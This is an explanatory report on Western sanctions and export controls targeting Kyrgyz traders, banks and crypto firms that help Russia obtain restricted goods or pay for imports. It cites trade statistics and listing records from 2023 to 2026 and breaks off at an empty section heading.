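# US and EU sanctions on Kyrgyz firms over re-exports to Russia

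## How restricted goods reach Russia through Kyrgyzstan, and the lists used against the trade

Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have put Kyrgyz trading companies, banks and crypto firms on sanctions and export-control lists for helping Russia obtain or pay for restricted goods. Kyrgyzstan is a landlocked Central Asian country of about seven million people, with China to its south-east and Kazakhstan between it and Russia. Its government did not join the sanctions that Western states imposed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its traders do a large business in re-exports, importing goods and selling them on to Russia. In April 2026 the EU went beyond single companies and banned exports of two classes of goods to the whole country. Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026) reports that this was the first use of a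 power that dates from 2023.

The dispute is mainly about dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as microchips, machine tools and radio equipment. The EU, the US, the UK and Japan keep a list of the ones they most want to keep out of Russian weapons, called Common High Priority (CHP) items. The Atlantic Council's *Indirect China-Russia trade is bolstering Moscow's invasion of Ukraine* puts the list at fifty products. Each has a customs code, so officials can track it in trade statistics.

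### Why Kyrgyzstan

Kyrgyzstan belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), a customs union with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Armenia. Once goods have cleared customs in Kyrgyzstan, a lorry can carry them across Kazakhstan into Russia. Rao and van Houtte, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), point out that trade inside the union needs no customs declaration or inspection. So there is no routine check that might stop a shipment of chips, and often no record that it left Kyrgyzstan.

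Kyrgyzstan was re-exporting goods before the war. Kaminski and Raballand (2009), in *Entrepôt for Chinese Consumer Goods in Central Asia*, estimated that up to three quarters of the country's imports were re-exported unofficially, mostly through its bazaars. The largest bazaar, Dordoi in Bishkek, declined after the EAEU was formed, but RFE/RL's *Reexports To Russia* describes how the war gave its traders a new opening. Moscow aided the trade in May 2022 by allowing "parallel imports", goods that enter Russia through a third country without the trademark owner's consent, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia masters illegal trade schemes, Kyrgyzstan's dealings are booming*.

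### The path of one chip

The AD822, made by the American company Analog Devices, is an operational amplifier, a chip that strengthens weak electrical signals. Ukrainian forces found one in an Aqueduct, the tactical radio of a Russian armoured vehicle. In June 2023 the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL used commercial customs records to trace a shipment of the same series. RM Design and Development, a Bishkek company then two months old, had sent AD822 amplifiers in May 2022 to Mikropribor, an equally new company in the Russian arms-making city of Izhevsk. Over that year it sent Mikropribor more than 300 shipments of goods that Washington classed as high priority.

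Neither company looked like an electronics business. The Kyrgyz company's owner had run a paintball club, and Mikropribor's director was a karate coach who had also worked for the Izhevsk Radio Plant, a supplier to the Russian military. RFE/RL could not establish whether these amplifiers ended up in a weapon. Its account of the shipment starts in Bishkek and does not name the firm that sold the chips to RM Design.

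It does not trace Mikropribor's payment either. The best description of how the money moves comes from a man calling himself Andrei, whom RFE/RL reached through the website of a different Kyrgyz trading company. "The money and the contract go through Bishkek," he said, while the goods "go straight to Russia". If that is the usual practice, the Russian buyer pays the Bishkek company, the Bishkek company pays the supplier, and the supplier's bank sees an ordinary Kyrgyz customer.

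In an article for the Kyrgyz agency 24.kg titled *BBC*, Petchenko (2024) relays a BBC finding that two Bishkek companies supplied military-linked Russian firms with $2.1 million of equipment from Beck Optronic Solutions, a British optics maker. In *Sanction breakers*, Forbidden Stories counted more than 2,500 shipments of parts, worth over $20 million, from the Bishkek firm Service Fly Bishkek to a single customer.

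### What the trade figures show

Nobody has a complete count of this trade, and the available series measure different things. Open Dialogue Foundation, a campaign group, cites official Kyrgyz statistics for 2021 and 2022. Index1520's *Diversification of cargo flow from Kyrgyzstan to Russia and Belarus* (2024) takes its 2023 figure from the Kyrgyz statistics office. The IMF's *Kyrgyz Republic 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) has the fullest accounts of later years. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reproduces European Commission data in euros in *Kyrgyzstan's Economic Boom Runs on Helping Aggressor State Russia Skirt Sanctions*.

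| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz imports of goods | $5.5bn | $9.6bn | – | – | Open Dialogue Foundation |
| Kyrgyz imports of goods and services | – | $10.7bn | $14.5bn | $17.2bn | IMF |
| Recorded exports to Russia | $393m | $963m | – | – | Open Dialogue Foundation |
| Recorded trade with Russia, both directions | – | $3.5bn | $2.9bn | – | Index1520 |
| Imports from the EU | €230m | €1.2bn | – | nearly €2.8bn | United24 Media |

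Kyrgyzstan's recorded exports to Russia are plainly too low. Rao and van Houtte noticed that non-oil imports nearly doubled in 2022 with no matching rise in domestic consumption, and that foreign currency worth nearly 37 percent of GDP flowed in without explanation. They concluded that traders had re-exported about 30 percent of all imports unrecorded, mainly to Russia. With imports of $9.6 billion, that is about $2.9 billion, three times the official export figure. The IMF cut its estimate of the 2023 current account deficit from 45 percent of GDP to about 8 percent after allowing for such re-exports, a correction of roughly $5.6 billion. The same correction for the first three quarters of 2024 is about $4 billion. The IMF describes the goods as mostly consumer products going from China to Russia.

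Restricted electronics are a small part of these sums. According to OEC, a trade database, recorded Kyrgyz exports of integrated circuits to Russia were $659,000 in 2022, up from about $6,000 the year before. Kyrgyzstan imported $10.9 million of integrated circuits in 2022 and recorded exports of only $2 million to all countries. Local firms may have used the rest or sent some of it abroad unrecorded, but the customs data don't show which. Even small sums matter, because a few hundred thousand dollars buys many amplifiers. Cars make up a much larger part of the trade. OCCRP's *'We Know No Borders'* found that Kyrgyz imports of vehicles from the EU rose from $8.8 million in 2020 and 2021 to about $730 million over the next two years.

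Other goods were never recorded as entering Kyrgyzstan. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, compared what EU countries and the UK recorded as exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with what those three countries recorded as arriving. From 2017 to 2021 the two counts nearly matched for a typical product. In 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion of goods a year were recorded as exports but not as arrivals. Lorries bound for Central Asia cross Russia, and some probably unloaded there. Late arrivals and differences in how customs offices value freight also produce gaps, but those existed before the war, and the economists found no comparable jump in the gap for EU trade with India.

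The gap between declared shipments and recorded arrivals was widest for sanctioned goods. Relative to other destinations, the ratio of arrivals to shipments fell by about 57 percent for industrial goods and 49 percent for dual-use goods. It also fell by 38 percent for unsanctioned goods, so not every missing shipment broke sanctions. Many Western brands had left Russia voluntarily, and Russians still wanted their products.

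Chupilkin and colleagues give the dollar total only for the three countries combined. That total is in addition to the IMF's estimate, because the IMF was counting goods that Kyrgyz customs had recorded on arrival. Kyrgyz officers can, in principle, check goods that enter their country and ask where they are going next, but they cannot inspect goods unloaded in Russia before reaching Kyrgyzstan. The exporting states have to stop those shipments. The EU tried to do so in February 2023 by banning the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and the missing share of those goods then fell relative to that of other goods.

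In the same data, EU and UK exports of restricted goods to the three countries grew more after the sanctions than other exports did. The extra growth was about 55 percent for products that rarely need a letter of credit, a bank's guarantee of payment, and about 21 percent for products where such guarantees are common. Banks at both ends of a letter of credit have to check the customer, which seems to put some traders off.

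China's figures are even less clear. RFE/RL's *China-Kyrgyzstan Trade Gap Widens As Conflicting Data Raises Transparency Concerns* reports that the Chinese and Kyrgyz counts of their 2024 trade differ by $17.1 billion. Kyrgyz customs officials say China counts goods that only pass through Kyrgyzstan to Uzbekistan or Tajikistan. That must explain part of the gap, but traders also told RFE/RL about missing invoices and false prices. A purely innocent explanation is hard to believe because the Atlantic Council lists $3.16 billion of Chinese vehicle-related exports to Kyrgyzstan in 2023, about a fifth of the country's GDP. Kharon, a sanctions-data company, quotes a research institute on a similar gap for 2025. The institute thinks both governments' totals are "likely wrong" and the true figure lies in between.

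### Whether the trade breaks Kyrgyz law

Most of this trade probably does not break Kyrgyz law. Western sanctions are not part of that law, most of the goods are consumer products, and the EAEU requires no declaration for sending them on to Russia. Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* quotes a Washington think tank, the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, as saying that even Western dual-use electronics enter Kyrgyzstan as civilian goods and are "then legally exported into Russia under local trade codes".

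Re-exporting dual-use goods may not be legal under Kyrgyz law. The US International Trade Administration's *Kyrgyzstan Country Commercial Guide* states that the Kyrgyz customs service added these goods to its risk-management system and that exporters need a licence for them. A Bishkek firm that sends chips to Izhevsk without a licence would be breaking Kyrgyz rules, even if no officer checks the shipment. Some of the trade in Chinese goods is also illegal, for reasons unrelated to sanctions. In 2023 the authorities exposed a ring of customs officials and companies who registered Chinese goods as transit to Uzbekistan and sold them in Kyrgyzstan without paying duty.

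### The American lists

The Kyrgyz side of the trade is largely legal in Kyrgyzstan, so Western governments focus on exporters and banks within their own jurisdiction and try to discourage business with Kyrgyz intermediaries.

The most severe American measure is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List), to which it added four Kyrgyz companies in July 2023. A listing freezes the company's US assets and bars Americans, and anyone acting on US territory, from dealing with it or with any business in which it holds at least a 50% stake. The Treasury does not need a conviction or a court order. Under the executive order it uses for Russia, it must find that the company works in a named sector of the Russian economy or has materially supported someone already blocked. It compiles a file, which is sometimes partly secret, and American courts largely defer to its decision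 on review. A listing can hurt a Bishkek trader that has no US assets, because most international dollar payments pass through US banks.

Secondary sanctions are meant for foreign firms that the SDN prohibition does not bind, such as a Kyrgyz bank that pays a listed company in roubles. Under an order of December 2023, a foreign bank that handles a significant transaction involving Russia's military-industrial base risks being blocked or losing its accounts at American banks. A foreign trading firm that materially supports a blocked party can be added to the SDN List. These measures can apply even if no American took part in the deal, and the Treasury decides whether a transaction was significant.

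The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts the goods a company can receive but does not freeze its assets. Anyone who wants to send a listed company an item under US export control needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. The rule binds sellers of any nationality, because US controls still apply to an item after it is exported. A German or Chinese distributor, for example, may not pass an American chip to a listed Bishkek firm without a licence. The rule also covers some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or technology. The company can still trade in everything else. A committee of government departments can list a company if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or is likely to.

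### The European lists

EU sanctions bind people and companies in the EU, EU citizens anywhere, companies formed under a member state's law, and business done on EU territory. They therefore do not apply to a Chinese factory selling Chinese machine tools to Bishkek. Member states adopt the sanctions unanimously, in numbered rounds called packages. When they list a company, they must give reasons, and the company can sue in the EU's General Court, which checks whether the reasons have a solid enough factual basis.

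The asset freeze under Regulation 269/2014 is the closest EU equivalent of an SDN listing. It blocks all assets the listed party holds in the EU and bars everyone bound by EU law from making money or goods of any kind available to it, directly or indirectly.

An Annex IV listing, under Regulation 833/2014, is narrower. It sharply restricts the dual-use and advanced goods that EU exporters may send to the named company, but does not freeze its bank accounts. The EU lists companies for supporting Russia's military and industrial complex. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) makes clear that this includes companies outside Russia that help only indirectly, such as those that enable machine tools, microelectronics or drone parts to reach Russia despite the export bans.

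A transaction ban forbids EU companies and citizens to do business with a named bank or platform, but does not freeze its property. The EU usually imposes one on institutions outside Russia for joining the Russian central bank's payment-messaging system or helping others evade sanctions. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union lifted the bans on five institutions that had closed the loopholes in question, and imposed bans on four others.

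The anti-circumvention tool, Article 12f of Regulation 833/2014, lets the EU forbid its exporters to sell chosen goods to anyone in a particular country, provided the EU already bans the export of those goods to Russia. The 2023 text, quoted in Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026), calls such bans "exceptional, last-resort measures". The EU must first have tried listing individual companies and talking to the government. It must then be clear from the volume, type or systemic nature of the evasion that those steps were not enough, and the country must present a "continuing and particularly high risk". The evidence is therefore trade statistics and the government's record, and the EU need not prove anything against individual buyers. The ban applies to a Kyrgyz workshop that wants a European machining centre for its own use as well as to re-exporters.

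## 2023 and 2024: trading companies are listed and Bishkek adopts its first controls

The EU publicly raised the re-exports with Bishkek on 28 March 2023, when David O'Sullivan, its special envoy for sanctions, met reporters there. According to CentralasianLIGHT's *Central Asian countries may start having problems with EU* (2023), he asked whether Europe's exports to Kyrgyzstan were "flowing to Russia". He allowed that the Kyrgyz might instead be consuming more, or that traders might be sending the goods on to other countries, which did not bother the EU.

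According to that account, exports of some products had grown by more than 300 percent. BM.GE's *EU Official Calls On Countries Incl. Georgia* (2023) gives the same figure for all EU goods going to a wider group of countries, including Armenia, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. Neither claim looks inflated for Kyrgyzstan, whose total imports from the EU grew about fivefold in 2022.

O'Sullivan said the EU respected the opinion of countries that did not support the sanctions, but "we wouldn't want them to become a platform for circumventing sanctions" (The Diplomat, *EU Sanctions Envoy Strikes Positive Tone in Astana*, 2023). He also warned that the issue could hinder relations between the EU and Kyrgyzstan.

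RFE/RL's *EU Official Calls On Kyrgyzstan To Prevent Russia From Evading Sanctions* reports that the economy minister, Daniyar Amangeldiev, said Bishkek could not guarantee that no sanctioned goods were going to Russia. This was probably accurate, given the lack of customs checks inside the EAEU. The EU held its first sanctions training in Bishkek the same year, according to its diplomatic service's *EU Sanctions Training Workshops conducted in Bishkek* (EEAS, 2026).

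American officials, too, lobbied Bishkek for months before they put anyone there on the SDN List, according to bne IntelliNews' *US hits Kyrgyzstan with war sanctions*. Their best-documented trip that spring was to Kazakhstan, where Elizabeth Rosenberg of the US Treasury and Matthew Axelrod of the Commerce Department joined O'Sullivan in Astana and Almaty from 23 to 26 April, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2023). O'Sullivan's second tour of the region that year covered Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. In Astana he thanked the Kazakh authorities for "decreasing the re-export of items" likely to end up in Russian military equipment.

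### A refused inspection

On 19 May 2023, the Commerce Department added a heading for Kyrgyzstan to the Entity List for the first time and listed one company under it, Tro.Ya, with addresses in Bishkek and the nearby town of Tokmok. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) explains that Tro.Ya was listed because it had prevented an end-use check and because there was a risk that it would divert goods to Russia. In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that the goods are at the location given in the paperwork.

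The notice contains no allegation that Tro.Ya sent anything to Russia and does not identify the goods the officials wanted to see. A company can therefore be put on this list for refusing to answer the question O'Sullivan had asked in public. Getting off the list is also harder than getting onto it, because the committee in charge adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

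### The four companies of July 2023

Two months later the Treasury put four Kyrgyz companies on the SDN List. One was RM Design and Development, the Bishkek firm that had sent amplifier chips to Izhevsk. The firm was founded in March 2022 and, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Impede Russian Access to Battlefield Supplies and Target Revenue Generators*, had since sent hundreds of shipments of semiconductor devices, integrated circuits and capacitors to Russia.

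The Treasury named three of RM Design's Russian buyers and listed them the same day. Basis Trade Prosoft sells industrial computers and radio-electronic components, Radiotekhsnab imports and wholesales electronics, and Region-Prof supplies automation equipment and parts. The release does not mention Mikropribor, the Izhevsk buyer that RFE/RL had found, though it makes clear that RM Design had other customers. It also does not name the suppliers who sold the goods to RM Design.

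The Treasury alleged a fairly indirect link between RM Design and weapons production. It said the company's customers included firms that "have supplied electronics to Russia-based defense companies", so the goods were at least two sales away from an arms factory. The Treasury did not have to show a closer link, because it listed RM Design for operating in the electronics sector of the Russian economy, which a company in Bishkek can do by selling to Russians.

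Tatyana Ivanova, a Russian citizen, owned and ran Siaisi, or CIC, a Russian electronics company. She was also the owner and general director of Progress Lider, a Kyrgyz wholesaler that dates from March 2022 and made numerous shipments to CIC. The Treasury listed CIC and Ivanova for working in Russia's electronics sector, and Progress Lider for materially supporting CIC.

GTME Tekhnologii, which started in June 2022, had made dozens of shipments, mostly to a Russian vendor called Technologies Systems and Complexes. The shipments included integrated circuits and tantalum capacitors, which store electric charge. The customs codes for both were on a list that US agencies had sent to banks in May 2023, based mainly on parts that Ukrainians had recovered from Russian weapons. The fourth company, Cargoline, had shipped millions of dollars' worth of foreign-made aviation equipment, some of it directly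 to airlines under US export controls.

Six of the companies listed that day had already appeared in RFE/RL's investigation: RM Design, its three named buyers, GTME and GTME's main customer. The overlap means that reporters with commercial customs data could find much of this trade without secret intelligence, and presumably the Kyrgyz authorities could too. It doesn't prove that the Treasury worked from RFE/RL's reporting, since both may have used the same trade records.

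Kyrgyzstan had issued its denial a few hours before the listings came out. According to bne IntelliNews, the security service said that neither the state nor state companies had taken part, but did not rule out that private firms had. An agency report in The Moscow Times (2023) quotes the admission of a "possible involvement of private companies" and adds that the government was investigating.

The denial is consistent with the Treasury's case, because the Treasury did not accuse the Kyrgyz state of running any of the four companies. But the denial did not address the Western complaint that the state was letting the trade happen. "Private companies" is also an imprecise description of a firm like Progress Lider, whose Kyrgyz registration served its Russian owner's business.

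### Thirteen companies by the end of 2024

US and EU authorities listed at least thirteen Kyrgyz trading companies in 2023 and 2024. A dash in the table means that 24.kg, the Kyrgyz news agency that reported the listing, gave no reason for it.

| Date | Authority and list | Company | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | US Commerce, Entity List | Tro.Ya | Prevented an end-use check; risk of diversion to Russia |
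| 20 July 2023 | US Treasury, SDN List | RM Design and Development | Operates in Russia's electronics sector |
| 20 July 2023 | US Treasury, SDN List | Progress Lider | Material support for CIC |
| 20 July 2023 | US Treasury, SDN List | GTME Tekhnologii | Operates in Russia's technology sector |
| 20 July 2023 | US Treasury, SDN List | Cargoline | Operates in Russia's aerospace sector |
| 12 December 2023 | US Treasury, SDN List | Weitmann Handeln Allianz | Operates in Russia's technology sector |
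| February 2024 | US, SDN List | UCON Company | Activity supporting Russia's military-industrial base |
| 12 June 2024 | US Treasury, SDN List | Nova Proekt | Operates in Russia's manufacturing sector |
| June 2024 | US, SDN List | Transit Service Bishkek (TSB) | – |
| 25 June 2024 | EU, Annex IV | Muller Markt | No individual ground |
| 25 June 2024 | EU, Annex IV | Profflab | No individual ground |
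| August 2024 | US, SDN List | Akforta | – |
| 30 October 2024 | US State Department, SDN List | Service Fly Bishkek | Sent CHP items to a Russian company |

The evidence behind these listings varies considerably. Weitmann offered foreign clients supply, logistics and customs clearance. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Imposes Sanctions on More Than 150 Individuals and Entities* (2023) alleges that Weitmann sent Russia hundreds of shipments of computers and disk drives, but names no buyer. The release labels the goods of several Turkish firms "common high priority items", but not Weitmann's. For UCON, Azernews' *Another company from Kyrgyzstan included in U.S. sanctions list* (2024) gives only the general ground in the table.

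### A construction firm that bought machine tools

Nova Proekt was registered in Bishkek in August 2022 and developed construction projects, according to 24.kg's *Two more companies from Kyrgyzstan get into U.S. sanctions list*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *As Russia Completes Transition to a Full War Economy* alleges that Dmitrii Alikhanov named the company as a "falsified end-user" while working with European machine-tool makers to obtain machinery for users in Russia. Alikhanov ran Newton-ITM, a Russian company that supplies metalworking equipment and makes high-precision parts for the aerospace industry.

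This arrangement works because a European manufacturer that can't sell a machine to a Russian aerospace supplier may well be able to sell it to a company in Bishkek. Intermediaries in Türkiye, China and Hong Kong then helped ship machine tools to Newton-ITM. The Treasury doesn't claim that any of the machines passed through Kyrgyzstan, and if none did, Kyrgyz customs officers had no chance to inspect them. The manufacturers could still have asked why a firm that develops construction projects needed machine tools.

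The EU adopted its 14th package twelve days after the Treasury listed Nova Proekt. The new Annex IV entries in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1745* (2024) include two Bishkek firms, Muller Markt and Profflab. They omit the companies that Washington listed in 2023. They also omit Nova Proekt, although the machines in its case came from European makers. The EU and the US were evidently not working from a common list of Kyrgyz suspects, or at least were not acting at the same speed.

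The annex lists the names, addresses and registration numbers of Muller Markt and Profflab, but not what either company shipped. WorldECR's *Latest EU sanctions package targets Russian LNG, cracks down on circumvention* (2024) describes the Kyrgyz entities in the package, like those from China, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the Emirates, as targets for alleged circumvention. Akchabar's *EU imposes 16th package of sanctions* (2025) describes both companies as general wholesalers with foreign participation, registered in May and March 2022. It dates their listing to February 2025, but the regulation shows they had been on the annex since June 2024.

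The companies in the later American listings vary in age and business. TSB, a wholesaler based in a village near Bishkek, dates from 2015. Akforta was registered in 2004 and its main activity is software development, according to 24.kg's *Bishkek-based Akforta company sanctioned by USA*.

Service Fly Bishkek was the last to be listed, in a round that the U.S. Department of State's *Notice Of Department of State Actions* (2025) dates to 30 October 2024. According to the allegation reported in 24.kg's *Another company from Kyrgyzstan gets into U.S. sanctions list*, the firm sent the Russian company Warehouse Foress more than $1.2 million of American and European common high-priority (CHP) items between January and May 2024, including microelectronic and aviation components. This is a small part of the trade that Forbidden Stories attributed to Service Fly.

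*Four Central Asian entities added to US sanctions list* (Kumenov, Jones and Machaidze, 2024) also counts one Kyrgyz entity in the October round. It describes all four Central Asian entities as supplying Russia by way of China. That description fits the article's Kazakh and Uzbek machine-tool traders better than it fits Service Fly, whose goods went to a Russian buyer, according to the State Department.

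### The first controls, and the companies after listing

In its first controls on dual-use goods, Bishkek required exporters to hold a licence and tightened customs scrutiny through the risk-management system. The licence requirement is hard to enforce without customs checks on the way to Russia.

The Service Fly case suggests that some goods got past the controls, although the company's shipments may have begun before the licence rule took effect. If the rule was already in force, either an official licensed the exports or the company sent them without a licence, and both would reflect poorly on enforcement. 24.kg's reports of the June and October 2024 listings mention no Kyrgyz case against any of the companies and no result from the investigation the government announced in July 2023.

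An American court case suggests that RM Design's business did not stop with its listing. In September 2023, two months after the Treasury acted, US customs officers at Miami airport detained landing gear for a Boeing 737-800. The Justice Department asked a court for permission to keep it on 1 May 2024. According to U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024), someone had paid $1.55 million for the gear on behalf of a Kyrgyz company that ships dual-use goods to Russia, in violation of the sanctions on RM Design. (The release misdates those sanctions to July 2022.)

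This was a complaint, not a judgment, but if it is right, people were still buying aircraft parts for RM Design or through it after July 2023. The goods named in the company's listing do not include aircraft parts. The seizure also shows that an SDN listing works best when the goods are in the United States. American officers could take the landing gear because it was in Miami, but they had no such power over chips travelling from Shenzhen to Bishkek.

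The known registration dates give little support to the idea that listed traders simply registered new companies and carried on. Six of the companies listed after July 2023 have a published registration date, and all six already existed when the Treasury acted against the first four companies that month. Four of the six were registered in 2022, as were all four of the July companies. Washington and Brussels therefore seem to have been working through firms founded in the first months of the war, along with a few older ones. An existing firm could still have taken over a listed firm's customers, which registration dates would not show.

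Carrying on became riskier in June 2024, when the Treasury widened its threat of secondary sanctions against foreign banks on the same day it listed Nova Proekt. It now counted everyone it had blocked under its main Russia order as part of Russia's military-industrial base, including RM Design and the other three companies blocked in July 2023. A Kyrgyz bank therefore risked sanctions if it handled a significant payment for any of them, even one made in soms between two local accounts.

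## 2025 and 2026: sanctions reach banks and crypto firms

The US Treasury carried out its threat against foreign banks on 15 January 2025 by putting Keremet Bank of Bishkek on the SDN List. No Kyrgyz bank had faced such restrictions before, according to Orda's *US Sanctions Kyrgyzstan's Keremet Bank*. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the listing as the first use of powers from an executive order, evidently the December 2023 order on banks that handle payments for Russia's military-industrial base. The US therefore waited more than a year to use those powers and used them first on a Kyrgyz bank, although far more of Russia's trade runs through China and Türkiye.

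### Keremet Bank

Keremet, formerly AsiaUniversalBank and then Rosinbank, belonged to the Kyrgyz state. In 2024 the Ministry of Finance sold a controlling stake to a firm that the Treasury considers close to a Russian oligarch with ties to the Russian government. The Ukrainian news site Babel reports this allegation without naming the firm or the oligarch. The Uzbek outlet Daryo (2025) describes the bank as more than 97 percent state-owned in January 2025, which can't be right if the ministry had already sold the controlling stake. The figure probably dates from before the sale.

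Keremet's ownership matters because in July 2023 the Kyrgyz security service denied that the state or state companies took part in sanctions evasion. In the Treasury's account, the state was involved, but only as the bank's seller. Selling a bank does not violate sanctions, and the ministry may not have known what the buyer wanted it for.

The Treasury says that in the summer of 2024 Keremet officials began coordinating with Russian officials and with Promsvyazbank, a bank that Moscow nationalised in 2018 and uses to finance arms makers and service large defence contracts. It says Keremet then made cross-border transfers on Promsvyazbank's behalf. According to Orda's version of the Treasury statement, the purpose was to create a "sanctions circumvention center" for Russian trade payments.

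Promsvyazbank would want such a partner because the US had sanctioned it in 2022, which gave a supplier's bank in Shenzhen or Istanbul good reason to refuse its transfers. If Keremet sent the money instead, the supplier's bank would see a payment from a Kyrgyz bank that was not on any sanctions list. The Bishkek traders had offered their Russian customers much the same service by putting a Kyrgyz name on the contract.

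Accounts differ on the role of Ilan Shor, a Moldovan-Russian businessman under US sanctions whom a Moldovan court convicted over the theft of about a billion dollars from Moldovan banks. Babel calls him one of the key figures in the schemes between Moscow and Bishkek, while Daryo reports only that he took part in discussions about Keremet's role. Daryo's more limited claim is safer, since Shor could have taken part in discussions without running the scheme.

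Bank transfers leave no public trace, and the published allegation includes no transfer amounts or names of the scheme's customers, so an outsider can't test it as RFE/RL tested RM Design's shipments against customs records. The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Bank Hit by U.S. Treasury Department Sanctions* (2025) describes a secret channel for re-exporting dual-use goods, but the allegation is about payments and does not include a claim that Keremet moved or financed any particular shipment.

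The US Treasury Department announced sanctions on Keremet and a group of Russian and Chinese companies on the same day, in *Treasury Disrupts Russia’s Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025). According to the Kyiv Independent, Moscow and Beijing had set up clearing platforms in both countries to act as counterparties in payments for sensitive goods. The platforms let traders settle without sending money across the border. Keremet allegedly provided a more conventional service, which was easier for Washington to disrupt because a bank that makes international transfers needs other banks to accept them.

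### What the listing cost, and how Bishkek replied

Visa restricted Keremet's cards, and the United Kingdom added the bank to its sanctions list on 24 February 2025. The National Bank, Kyrgyzstan's central bank, responded to the US listing with assurances to the public. Daniyar Amangeldiev, the economy minister in 2023, objected to the US listing. Kyrgyz officials also asked the US ambassador to have listings lifted.

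Keremet planned to appeal. A listed bank normally petitions the Treasury first, and can then go to an American court. A petition is most likely to succeed when something has changed, such as the bank's owner or conduct. Keremet was evidently still under sanctions in April 2026, fifteen months after it was listed. Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package* treats the American and British measures as part of a continuing campaign, to which the EU was then adding its own.

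### Paying for imports with a rouble token

In August 2025 the American and British governments sanctioned Capital Bank of Central Asia, another Bishkek bank, and crypto firms linked to a token called A7A5. The British government said that Russia used Capital Bank to pay for military goods. Shor and Promsvyazbank own A7, the payments company behind the token.

A token can replace a correspondent bank, the usual weak point in a Russian import payment. Suppose a company in Izhevsk owes a supplier in Shenzhen $100,000. Their banks hold no accounts with each other, so the money has to pass through a third bank connected to both. For dollars, that bank is nearly always American or depends on an American one. It can see who is paying whom and block the payment.

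With A7A5, the Izhevsk company pays roubles into the system and receives tokens, each representing a rouble on deposit in Russia. It swaps them on a crypto exchange for tokens pegged to the dollar, then sends those to the supplier's digital wallet or to an agent who keeps them and pays the supplier in yuan from a Chinese account. The roubles stay in Russia while ownership of the tokens changes on a shared digital ledger, and no correspondent bank has to approve the payment.

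The method has weak points. Somebody on the exchange must be willing to trade dollar tokens for A7A5, and the supplier or agent eventually needs ordinary money. Issuers of dollar tokens can also freeze them in a particular wallet. A Russian firm can reduce the risk of a freeze by keeping its balance in A7A5 and buying dollar tokens only when a payment is due, which is probably a large part of A7A5's appeal.

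Kyrgyzstan mainly provides a legal base for the companies involved. Old Vector, which issues A7A5, is registered there, and so is Grinex, an exchange that the US Treasury describes as the successor to Garantex. The EU listed Garantex, a Russian exchange, in February 2025 because it gave sanctioned parties access to the global financial system. The goods need not pass through Kyrgyzstan, where customs officers could inspect them.

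The reported sums are very large, if accurate. The crypto-tracing company TRM Labs, which Krupka cites in The Ukrainian Week, found that the token and its network of wallets handled about $70 billion in risky flows tied to sanctioned activity in 2025. BeInCrypto's *EU’s 20th Sanctions Package Targets Entire Russian Crypto Sector Starting May 2026* reports that transfers passed $100 billion in early 2026, presumably counting from the launch.

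Neither number measures imports, because one token can change hands many times in the course of a single payment, and an exchange can move tokens between its own wallets. The $70 billion is about four times the IMF's figure for Kyrgyzstan's total imports in 2024, so most of it can't be payment for goods that went through Kyrgyzstan. The token is better understood as a Russian payment system registered in Kyrgyzstan.

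Traders can also settle without a token or a cross-border transfer. In its April 2026 regulation, the Council of the European Union describes firms that offer international transactions by netting and set-off. If a Russian exporter is due a million yuan from one Chinese company and a Russian importer owes a million to another, an agent can have the first Chinese company pay the second and settle the rouble side inside Russia. A ban on a bank or an exchange does not prevent this, but the regulation made it possible to ban dealings with the agents themselves.

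### Who listed whom, and when

The dates for EU transaction bans and for the ban on A7A5 are those on which they took effect, some weeks after adoption.

| Date | Authority | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | US | Keremet Bank | SDN List |
| 24 February 2025 | UK | Keremet Bank | UK sanctions list |
| 14 August 2025 | US | Grinex, Old Vector | SDN List |
| 20 August 2025 | UK | Capital Bank, Grinex, TengriCoin | UK sanctions list |
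| November 2025 | Canada | Capital Bank | Canadian sanctions |
| 25 November 2025 | EU | A7A5 | Ban on transactions in the token |
| 23 April 2026 | EU | TengriCoin | Probably an asset freeze |
| 14 May 2026 | EU | Keremet Bank, Capital Bank | Transaction ban |
| 13 August 2026 | EU | EcoIslamicBank | Transaction ban |

Press accounts of the sanctions on Keremet and Capital Bank disagree. Fergana says the United States and the United Kingdom had both sanctioned the two banks before the EU did. That is right for Keremet, but the US Treasury's August 2025 round targeted Grinex and the companies behind A7A5 and did not include Capital Bank.

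The sources also disagree about the type of sanctions imposed on TengriCoin, a Kyrgyz company that runs the exchange Meer. A second Mondaq article, on the EU's April 2026 package, describes the company's listing as an extension of the ban on particular crypto-assets, made because traders had exchanged substantial volumes of A7A5 on Meer. BeInCrypto describes personal sanctions on the exchange's operator, which would mean an asset freeze.

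BeInCrypto is probably right. The 27 February draft annexes to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026) list the third-country banks and tokens that EU companies must avoid, and TengriCoin is not among them. The Council of the EU (2026) also added 80 entities to its separate asset-freeze list on the day it adopted the package, and an operator under personal sanctions would appear on that list.

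### Two Kyrgyz banks in a category of their own

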